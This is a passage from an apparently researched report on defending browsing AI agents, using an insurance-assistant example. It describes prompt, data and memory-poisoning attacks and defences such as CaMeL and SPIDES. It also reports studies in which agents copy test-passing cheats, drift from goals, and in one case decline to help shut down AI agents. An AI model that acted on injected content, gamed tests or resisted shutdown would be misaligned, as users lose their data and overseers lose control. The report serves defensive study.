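Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's version also covers harm without data theft, such as a payment for the fake Python licence.

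The insurance assistant could follow the rule in three ways.

| What the assistant gives up | What it can still do | What the hostile forum post can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Read the letters and fill in forms on the insurers' own sites | Nothing, because the assistant never opens it |
| Private data | Search the whole web and fill in forms | Skew a comparison that ignores the user's illness |
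| Sending or changing anything without approval | Read both the letters and the forum | Skew the recommendation |

The option in the top row restricts what the agent reads, so the rule doesn't entirely replace reading restrictions. It lets a developer choose that option when the agent needs both private data and the power to act.

Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. The assistant could search the web without access to private data, then lose its web and email access before it opens the letters. The hidden paragraph would still be in its context, but the assistant could not act on it. The change has to last for the rest of the session, because restoring web access would bring all three properties together again.

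David C relays a stricter idea from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger on a forum has no right to open the user's mailbox, so the assistant would lose that right after reading the stranger's thread. Under Meta's rule, it could still read the mail as long as it couldn't send it anywhere.

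Both rules are coarse. If the assistant trusts neither an insurer's price table nor an anonymous post, the rules treat the two much alike. They also treat a quote request to an insurer much like an email to a thief. A finer rule has to depend on which data influenced which action.

### How CaMeL plans before it reads

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and blocks actions that untrusted data has influenced. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich applied it to AI agents in a system called CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads.

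Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare three named plans in light of the clinic letters and email the result to a broker, whose address is on the broker's website. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the plans, extracts the premiums, opens the letters, makes the comparison, looks up the broker's address and sends the email.
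2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from a web page, a second, "quarantined" model reads the page. It has no tools, and it can only return a value, such as a premium, for the program to use.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. The letters might be readable only by the user and the clinic, and a comparison based on them would carry the same limit.
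5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the labels on its data, then allows or denies it.

The hidden paragraph can't add a search of the mailbox, because the planning model finished the program before any page loaded. But the attacker can still tamper with a value, for example by putting their own email address on a broker's hacked page. Separating the two models wouldn't catch this, because the program is supposed to send an email. The labels would catch it, because the address doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read the letters. A policy that strict would also block emails to the real broker until the user confirmed the address.

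CaMeL restricts what its planning model reads more strictly than any allowlist would, because that model reads no web text. This restriction is part of the reason CaMeL reliably limits what the agent can do.

Early results came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as email and a calendar. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a survey, reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections there and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure than simpler defences, such as marking outside text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. But AgentDojo's tools return neatly structured data, so a planner can largely predict what it will get.

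### Why a fixed plan is hard on the web

An agent's next step on the web often depends on the page it has just read. For example, if a user asks why an insurer refuses claims, the agent may find a complaint that mentions a court case, and the judgment in that case may point to a clause in the policy. A planning model that can't read the complaint won't have the information it needs to look for the judgment.

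Even routine steps are hard to predict, because a site may show a cookie notice, move a button or ask the visitor to log in. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with branches for everything it expects might happen. At each branch, quarantined models check the screen, for example for a cookie notice, and the program follows the matching path.

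These programs for computer tasks average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo programs. About half the steps are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt.

Many tasks still fail. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while looking at the screen freely. When it had to follow a program written in advance, it solved 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. They report the 57% as the performance their system can retain, but that figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for changing a font but would be a poor way to submit an insurance application.

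A planner can also choose one step at a time while the software hides the results of earlier steps. Microsoft's Fides system works this way. In the same study, Fides completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

### Data injection

Attackers can also exploit the branches in an approved program. In data injection, the attacker supplies false data that the agent uses to choose an action, and doesn't need to include any instruction. For example, if the assistant's program requests a quote from whichever plan is cheapest, an attacker could post a fake listing with a very low premium. The program would then send the user's details to the attacker, even though every step was approved.

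Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that push a program down one of its own branches. In one of their attacks, an advert imitates a cookie notice, so the program's routine for closing such notices clicks the advert and lands on the attacker's site. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped this attack in ordinary image adverts but not in a more flexible type of banner. In another attack, tiny changes to an advert's pixels fooled both the quarantined model and a second model that checked its answer.

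Masking strangers' text doesn't solve this problem either. Zverev and colleagues tested UCM, which replaces outside content with placeholders, against each kind of attack separately. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but between 43% and 63% of data injections succeeded, depending on the model. The tests included only six data-injection scenarios, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a two-model system with no policies on data, compared with 94.4% against an ordinary agent. Because the researchers designed the benchmark to test their own defence, these rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work on a typical site. They do show that fixing the plan in advance gives little protection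 when the attacker controls the facts the plan depends on.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

CaMeL's policies are easiest to write for tools with a clear purpose, such as one that sends email. They are harder to write for clicks, because a click might open a menu or buy an insurance policy, depending on where it lands.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the network requests that the browser sends after a click, because a request to place an order looks the same to the website however the agent reached the button. It relies on an "agent sitemap", in which a site's developers list the requests that matter for security and what each one does. The developers, or another trusted party, also write a set of permissions, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order below a price limit.

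Before the task starts, a language model picks the permissions the task needs, using only the user's request and the permission descriptions. The user confirms them once, and a Chrome extension then blocks web requests that they don't allow. The extension can also count web requests, so that an agent with a $50 limit can't place two $49 orders.

The threat model covers attackers who can post on a trusted site or who run a site that the agent visits. To test the worst case, Meng and colleagues assumed an attacker had complete control of the agent and wrote 12 scripts to carry out the attacker's goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project. The extension blocked all 12. Each goal needed an action outside the agent's permissions, so the test shows that the blocking works, but not that the permissions will always be narrow enough.

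The checks add little delay. Eleven steps on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without the extension, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300, an increase of 7.25% to 15%. Leading models of 2025 chose exactly the right permissions in at least 94% of tasks in each category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time.

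The insurance task fits this scheme badly. CELLMATE rejects requests that don't name the websites, so a request to compare three plans "online" would get no permissions. If the user gave the assistant permission to send email, a hijacked assistant could send the clinic letters to the attacker. Meng and colleagues don't track whether hostile text influenced a permitted request.

Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, combines request checks with a program written in advance. It gives each branch of the program its own permissions, and it blocked every attack in their benchmark. This result depends on good sitemaps. In a separate test on GitLab and Reddit, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA had only a list of allowed sites, because the attackers misused other functions on those sites. None succeeded when it had sitemaps. It is uncertain whether many site owners will publish sitemaps, since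 some earn money from human visitors and may not want agents at all.

COBRA also reduces what a capable agent can do. On 361 everyday computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% when it could react freely and 38.8% when it did both the planning and the reading inside COBRA, almost a quarter fewer.

### Labels on each part of a page

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, lets the agent choose each step as it goes instead of requiring a full plan. The software hides untrusted or private content until the agent requests it.

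In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of trusted websites and has accounts only on those. The sites' owners label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted, and name the sites that may receive any private data in it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

In the insurance task, the assistant would see a placeholder instead of the forum post. It could ask a quarantined model to summarise the post and pass the summary to the user without reading it. It could also read the post itself, but SPIDES would then permanently mark the whole session as untrusted. After that, the assistant would need the user's approval to click or submit anything on a trusted site, including the user's webmail. It could still browse untrusted sites without approval, as long as it didn't send them private data.

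The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The attackers could run a website, post on a trusted one or control a frame within it. For the 50 attacks with injected instructions, the researchers assumed that once hostile text reached a model, the attacker chose what the model did next. Between 57% and 96% of all attacks succeeded against undefended agents, and none succeeded against SPIDES.

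The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed, calculated from the published results for two groups of tasks.

| Model | Without a defence | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Safety classifiers affected the Opus results by blocking some responses when passwords or phishing messages were visible. Hiding that material avoided some of the refusals. The other three models lost 5 to 11 percentage points, much less than in the tests of fixed plans, though the tasks were different. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task.

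As with UCM, the biggest practical obstacle is that website owners would have to add labels and keep them accurate. The labels also can't always distinguish two users of the same site, so some leaks within a site could go undetected.

### Will the user read the request?

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. In the tests of ordinary tasks, the researchers approved every request. In the attack tests, they assumed an ideal user who refuses any request the attacker has influenced, so the zero does not account for users who approve such a request by mistake.

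Real users have little reason to stay that alert. At the average rate of injections on the open web, only about one insurance comparison in 10,000 would include an injection. If each comparison needed 1.84 approvals, users would see roughly 18,000 requests for every comparison that included one, nearly all of them harmless. A user who has approved hundreds of requests without a problem will probably approve the next one too. An attacker who targeted insurance assistants would make injections more common, but users would still be in the habit of approving requests.

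Willison doubts that ordinary users can make good security decisions about browser agents, even when they must approve risky actions. When he first used Claude's browser extension successfully, in December 2025, the task took under two minutes and he watched it closely throughout. A user can't realistically watch an agent that closely when it works all night.

Users can judge an approval request more easily when it shows the information that would be sent, as ChatGPT's warning about a suspicious address does. A user who sees a child's diagnosis there has a clear reason to refuse, but a request to approve "sending a message" would not show that the message included the diagnosis.

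The timing of permission requests also matters. CELLMATE asks before the agent has read anything, so a hostile page can't make a dangerous request look routine. Foerster and colleagues point out that a user could likewise inspect a CaMeL program before it runs. But a user who approves permissions in advance doesn't know what the agent will find, and may allow too much to keep the task from failing halfway.

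Developers could instead have another model approve actions. Meta says human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and it is researching oversight agents for these cases. Anthropic already uses a classifier for this in auto mode, which became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026, as Willison reports. Using a classifier avoids the fatigue people feel when they review many requests, but an attacker may be able to fool the classifier, so it can't offer the guarantee that a fixed rule gives.

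A fixed rule would be simpler for the insurance assistant. It could email only the user, with no approval button for other addresses. The user would have to forward the comparison to the broker by hand, which is a small inconvenience in exchange for keeping the letters safe.

### Harm that needs no forbidden action

None of these limits can block a wrong answer, because the assistant must be free to give the recommendation the user asked for. If a comparison site lists a plan's deductible as $500 when it is $5,000, CaMeL's quarantined model will return $500 and the program will use it. The labels record the figure's source, so the assistant could tell the user which site to check, but they can't show that the figure is false.

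The security results don't measure this kind of harm. An attack on SPIDES counts as successful only if the agent takes an unauthorised action or leaks private data. Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the Rule of Two and still give the user misinformation. If the user then signs up for the wrong plan, limits on the assistant's actions don't apply, because the user took the action.

Restricting the assistant's actions also doesn't prevent a biased recommendation. Reading dozens of frightening stories on the forum might make it favour expensive cover, even if every story is true. If its preferences shifted during the task, that would affect which plan it praised and which drawbacks it left out, and its permissions would allow both.

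Zingrillo and colleagues found a similar gap in actions that produce text. Two comments can use the same permitted request and differ only in whether they are offensive. A program can check where a comment is going, but deciding whether the agent should post it requires judging its meaning.

Limits on actions matter most for an assistant with access to a mailbox, a payment card or an account it can change. They add almost nothing for one that only searches public pages and writes a summary, because it can already do very little. The main risk to its user is that the summary is wrong.

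## Does what an agent reads change its values?

Suppose the insurance user wants the best value for money, but the assistant reads sixty true posts about refused cancer claims and then favours the most expensive cover. Neither limits on its actions nor a scanner for injections would prevent this.

Some models' values do shift in response to what they read. The evidence is clearest for long, one-sided documents and records of other agents' work. There is much less evidence for ordinary browsing. Restarting with a fresh context probably removes most of the effect, unless the agent has saved something to memory.

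### Evidence, imitation and drift

A changed answer doesn't prove that the assistant's values have changed. The posts may show that one insurer refuses a third of all claims, and the user would then want the assistant to rank that insurer's plan lower. In that case, the assistant has learned more about the plans but is still looking for the best plan for the money.

An agent can imitate what it reads without learning anything new from it. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so after reading pages of angry complaints, it may write an angry summary. In-context value drift is a larger change, in which the agent begins to weigh things differently, even on questions the complaints didn't cover. For instance, it may treat a rare disaster as more important than the user said it was.

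All of this can happen while the weights stay the same. During a task, the weights work like a fixed formula, with the context as its input. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write p(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, and p(y | x, c) for that probability when the context contains text c. Reading changes only c, whereas training would change p itself.

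*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that small open models can treat what they read very differently as evidence and as a pattern to imitate. A model either reads how often a coin lands heads or sees a record of 64 tosses. The study then measures the model's estimate of the coin's bias and, separately, how it would continue the sequence. Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match, and almost ignored the stated rate, with a slope of 0.01. The models' estimates instead followed a stated rate more closely, with slopes of at least 0.5, compared with 0.02 to 0.32 for a record. A model's stated opinion after reading can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do, so a test for drift should measure both opinion and behavior.

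### Fifty-one political questions

Geng and colleagues asked six models from 2025 to support or oppose 51 policies, such as stricter gun control and more nuclear energy. Each model then read up to 80,000 words of a political work, summarised it and answered the questions again. Of the fourteen works used, half leaned conservative and half progressive. In a second version, an agent researched the same works on the web instead of reading them in full.

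To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the models small tasks in which the choice of action implies a political stance. In one, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny a traveller without documents. A denial counts as support for stricter immigration controls. The table shows the share of answers or actions that changed.

| Model | Stated belief, after reading | Stated belief, after research | Behaviour, after reading | Behaviour, after research |
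|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Grok 4's 27.2% is about 14 of the 51 questions, while GPT-5's 1.7% after research is less than one question. Stated beliefs shifted less after research than after reading in every model, but behaviour shifted by about the same amount after both.

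The averages combine works that had very different effects. Grok 4 changed 51% of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and just under 16% after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The models' stated beliefs generally moved towards the politics of the text. Most of their initial answers were progressive, so conservative works could change more of them. For two conservative works that the researchers tested at several lengths, the shift generally grew as the model read more, from 5,000 tokens up to 80,000, while for two progressive works it appeared early or not at all.

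The insurance assistant's dozen pages total about 30,000 tokens, which is within that range. But they come from rival insurers and other people who disagree, whereas a political book supports one view throughout. Sixty posts about refused cancer claims are more like the book in that respect.

Conversation changed some models' stated beliefs more than reading did. In a separate test on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debating another model, and 72.7% when the other model used facts to try to persuade it. A browsing agent that can reply to posts or chat with a company's sales bot might therefore be easier to influence than one that only reads.

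### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Geng and colleagues don't report repeating their questions with no reading in between, so nobody can subtract that ordinary variation from their results.

Random variation could be large. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, two separate answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a model that is 95% consistent, that is 9.5%, close to most of the figures for stated belief after research. A model that picked its usual action 86% of the time would change about 24% of its actions without reading anything. The researchers' statistical tests don't settle this, because they compare the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so random variation alone could produce a significant result.

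The differences between works are better evidence. Grok 4 changed 59% to 70% of its actions after reading four of the conservative works, but only 10% to 23% after reading the progressive ones. Random variation wouldn't depend on the work, so at least part of that shift is real. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 23% to 33% of its actions after reading each of the fourteen works, and 18% to 32% after researching each of them. This even pattern looks more like random variation, or a general effect of having a lot of text in the context, than persuasion.

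Of these tests, web research most closely resembles what a browsing agent does, but its results are the least certain. After research, Grok 4 changed its actions at least as often for progressive works as for conservative ones. The headline 24.7% figure may therefore include little or no political drift.

The results of the behaviour tasks could also have other explanations. An agent that denies entry to a traveller without documents may be acting on a view about immigration, or it may be following the rules of the job.

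All six models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026. Related experiments on newer models have had very mixed results.

### Hiding the relevant sentences

If particular arguments had changed the models' answers, removing those arguments should have prevented the change. Geng and colleagues tested this with six works and ten of the questions. For each question, they used software to find the sentences closest to it in meaning, replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 with a redaction mark, and had Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read what was left.

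Hiding more sentences didn't reliably reduce the shift. With conservative works, Grok 4 changed 86.7% of its answers when 10 sentences were hidden and 90.0% when 200 were. With progressive works, its rate rose from 73.3% to 83.3%, then fell to 53.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed fewer answers as more sentences were hidden from conservative works, but its highest rate for progressive works came when 200 were hidden. These rates come from a small selection of works and questions, so they aren't comparable with the averages for all 51.

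Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a work matters more than what it says about a given topic, but some of their results fit that conclusion poorly. Grok 4 also changed 90.0% of its answers when it read only the 50 sentences closest to each question in the conservative works. A simpler explanation is that a political book expresses its outlook throughout, so either the sentences closest to a question or the rest of the book is enough to change the answers. The 200 hidden sentences are also perhaps a twentieth of an 80,000-word text, and hiding half of the text might have had more effect.

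On either explanation, filtering by topic would be a weak defence. If a developer deleted every sentence on the forum that recommends expensive cover, the frightening stories would still be there. To remove the influence, the filter would have to drop whole threads, which would also remove the facts about which insurers refuse claims.

### Text to consult and text to continue

How a text reaches a model can matter more than what it contains. Afonin and colleagues found that a few bad answers on one narrow subject, placed in the context as examples, can lead a model to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned (trained further) on such answers. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin's team explained the in-context version as a conflict between a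 model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context.

Liu and colleagues tested why the examples have such a strong effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about investments or extreme sports, presented in two ways. In one, the answers appeared as an assistant's earlier replies, with a blank space for the next reply. In the other, they appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many of them on unrelated topics.

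When the model read the reckless answers as examples, its rate of misaligned replies rose by 30.0 percentage points for investments and 31.6 for sports. When it read the same answers as documents, less than 1% of its replies were misaligned. The gap remained on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger and medicine. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After reading the examples, the model advised cutting off the person's social support, but after reading the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

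Misalignment depended on whether the model took the text as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues added a request to continue in the documents' style, misaligned replies to the investment material rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request with safe documents produced no misaligned replies.

This is fairly good news for browsing agents, because a web page normally reaches the model as something to consult. But a user could accidentally change that, for example by asking the assistant to write its advice in the style of the forum. An attacker could put a similar request in a page, as a prompt injection aimed at the model's character instead of its tools. Models handle such requests differently. When the reckless answers arrived as tool results with a request to continue them, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 points, while Grok 4.1's stayed below 2%.

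GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between examples and documents in any form Liu and colleagues tried. Gemini gave misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time when asked to continue the text. When a system message (the developer's standing instructions) marked the text as untrusted evidence, the same requests produced no misaligned replies in four tests of 105 replies each. The researchers didn't test attacks refined against that message, and the results for injection filters suggest caution about any defence that hasn't been tested against such attacks.

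Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as a switch to an "evil persona". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues against this for fine-tuned models. In its tests, the harm faded as questions became less similar to the training examples, with similarity measured by the original model's internal representations. Prompting a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such pattern. These tests involved training, not reading, so they only hint at how browsing agents might behave. If reading works in a similar way, the forum would distort advice about health cover more than advice about car hire.

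### Taking over another agent's record

Agents also read what other agents have done. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions. They measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (G − B) / T,

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, B is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. A fund that follows its instructions completely scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and a fund that has abandoned its goal scores 1.

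Over 30 steps, the newer models resisted the messages almost perfectly, while the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini drifted. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the messages, generally moved the fund even further from its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests.

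Part of this may be inertia rather than a change in goals. In one version, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the instructions required the whole budget, including existing holdings, to serve the goal. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered. The researchers ran each test only five or ten times.

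Unlike a web page, the inherited record appeared in the context as the agent's own earlier steps. The experiment more closely matches products that switch models partway through a task, as Anthropic's fallback feature does. A user whose assistant starts on a cheap model and finishes on a better one can't assume the better model will correct the earlier one's priorities.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

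*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents respond to each other's cheating. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy the test and were told to report the problem instead. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

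Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.

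Agents seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and they often gave it as their reason for copying. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the record also contained working code for passing a test that honest code could not pass, so an agent that copied it may have learned a trick without coming to care less about the rules.

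A teammate's record is probably more influential than a web page because it concerns the same problem, comes from inside the team, and includes the system's own verdict. The closest thing to a web page in Vaid's experiments was a working cheat, shown to agents as a code snippet with no author. It raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. That is a real concern for a coding agent that looks up answers on a programming forum, but with so few cases the size of the effect is uncertain, and it is far below 94%.

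Honest text spread too. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating after three more rounds when the honest agents said nothing. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were. If the same holds for web pages, a restriction that removed honest warnings along with bad examples could make an agent's behaviour worse.

### When Grok looked itself up

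In July 2025, Grok 4 answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname. Its developer, xAI, explained that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme dated from earlier that month, when Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed those messages on outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which left it open to copying extremist ones.

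The surname answer is better described as a factual mistake than as a change in values. The model searched for information about itself, found a joke, and repeated it. The earlier episode looks more like the continuation effect in Liu and colleagues' tests, since the model's instructions were to match what it read.

xAI also described a case that involved opinions. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about an issue, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said, so as to match the company. The model was letting search results supply its preferences.

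The company responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. This is close to a reading restriction on a single topic. It inconveniences few users, because few need an agent to research itself, but it would have made no difference to the insurance assistant.

### Does a fresh context remove the shift?

If reading a text shifts a model's values but doesn't change its weights, the shift must in principle disappear once the text is no longer in its context. Geng and colleagues measured shifts only immediately after reading, so their work doesn't show how fast a shift fades as a long session continues.

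Vaid tested whether seeing an accepted cheat on one problem affects what an agent does on the next. After seeing one, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the team record for the new problem was empty. Only 32% cheated when the record for the first problem had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect had disappeared.

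An agent's notes can also carry text that someone designed to survive from one session to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that get agents to pass them on. They built chains in which two agents meet briefly, exchange messages, and then lose their context. Each agent keeps only its files, including SOUL.md, which the program adds to the agent's instructions at the start of every session. An automated search found messages that persuaded agents to copy the text into their files and repeat it to the next agent.

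Some of these messages carried opinions through as many as ten meetings. One agent had picked up the belief that AI systems have moral worth. In a later session, the researchers asked it for help shutting down some outdated AI agents, and it replied that it wasn't the right mind to advise on that. In other chains, the opinion faded or changed as each agent reworded it, but the agents still tried to pass something on.

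Where the text was saved made a large difference. In tests with messages that called for a specific action, agents with the message in SOUL.md, a file that becomes part of their instructions, passed it on successfully 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. A developer can therefore let an agent keep notes but not edit SOUL.md.

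The same study gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the messages on, though GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as a small Claude model. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. In a copy of a social network for AI agents, the agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts diluted the message, and the same search method failed to produce a message that spread. Web pages are more like that network than like a private conversation between two agents.

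### Poisoned memory

If an assistant remembers its user, an attacker has a more practical option, which is to change what the assistant believes the user wants. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this "sleeper memory poisoning" in *Hidden in Memory*. For example, a false note might record that the user prefers a certain insurer and doesn't mind a high deductible, then resurface when the user's insurance is up for renewal the next year.

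The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. Many assistants retrieve the memories closest in meaning to the user's request, so Pulipaka and colleagues reworded the false memories to resemble questions the user was likely to ask. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence later actions. In tests of the whole sequence, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack produced the intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations, depending on the setup.

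This attack doesn't change the model's values. The model still tries to serve the user but works from a false note about what the user wants, so training a model to have stable values wouldn't help. Clearing the context wouldn't help either, because the note is in storage.

No memory design that researchers have compared is safe. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 tasks, each spread over several sessions. Attackers could poison all five, though the effects on later behaviour varied widely. *MemSecBench* (2026) followed 310 cases from the first false note in memory to the attempt to remove it, and found that every combination of agent software and model it tested was vulnerable.

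*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against ordinary injections cover only part of the problem. It also reports that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve memories freely, but that this gives attackers more chances. The insurance assistant could avoid most of the risk by saving only what the user has typed or confirmed, but it would then forget some useful things, such as which sites had reliable prices.

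### Restricting, clearing, summarising or training

A reading restriction meant to prevent drift would need a different target from one meant to prevent injections. Blocking suspicious instructions doesn't prevent drift caused by true stories, and the masking test suggests that removing relevant sentences does little. Length and one-sidedness look like better targets. A developer could limit how much the assistant reads from any one source, such as five posts from a forum instead of sixty. This would lose some evidence, since sixty refused claims reveal more about an insurer than five do. None of these studies tested whether a mixture of opposing sources cancels out the shift.

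Clearing the context between tasks has little downside and doesn't require judging which pages are harmful. Clearing it in the middle of a task would also erase what the assistant had learned. The user could get much of the benefit by having one session read the forum and produce a table of refused claims for each insurer, then having a fresh session make the recommendation from the table. Menon and colleagues' results show that using a different model in the second session isn't enough if it inherits the first session's whole record.

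Splitting the work relies on a fairly neutral summary. Geng and colleagues suggest that research shifted stated beliefs less than reading did because research agents, partly for copyright reasons, keep only short excerpts and summaries. That supports summarising, but behaviour shifted almost as much after research as after reading, and they didn't compare full pages with summaries of the same pages. A summary can also pass on a slant through what it includes. A table of numbers carries less of the forum's tone than a page of prose, but whoever fills it in still chooses which claims to count.

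Labels on outside text have so far achieved the most relative to their drawbacks. One system message eliminated the effect in Liu and colleagues' tests, and one short warning nearly eliminated it in the experiments on spreading ideas. Both remove very little information. Like other markers on outside text, labels work only if the model follows them, but this limitation matters much less for pages by people who aren't attacking anyone.

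Training could make all of this less necessary. The large differences between models show that greater stability is possible, but none of these studies trained a model to be more stable, so we can't tell from them why GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are more stable than the others. More stability also isn't always better. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that holds to its goals under any pressure may also resist correction. And an assistant whose views no text could change would keep recommending an insurer even after reading solid evidence that the insurer doesn't pay claims.

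Developers would therefore need to train models to respond to changes in the facts they read but not to changes in tone, and test that they do. For example, the recommendation should stay the same if the forum's tone becomes more frightening but its facts don't change, and it should change if the refusal rate doubles while the tone stays the same. Until models pass such tests reliably, the user can make drift easier to spot by writing down, before the assistant reads anything, how much extra they would pay each month to avoid a large bill.

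## Can choosing an agent's sources protect it from false and slanted pages?

Injection filters, limits on actions and stable values all fail to protect the insurance user from a comparison site that lists a false deductible. The obvious protection is to have the assistant read only reliable sources. This works fairly well against sites already known to be unreliable, but much less well against new sites, falsehoods that reputable sites have copied, and accurate but one-sided pages.

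### Planted claims, copies and marketing

Some false pages are deliberate, such as a dishonest broker's fake review site, and others result from careless copying. If two comparison sites copy last year's deductible from a third, the assistant finds three pages with the same figure, all based on a single check.

Marketing is harder to classify. Companies now write pages so that AI search tools will pick them up, a practice called generative engine optimisation. An insurer could publish a guide to "the best family health plans" that has all its numbers right but looks like an independent comparison and puts the insurer's own plan first.

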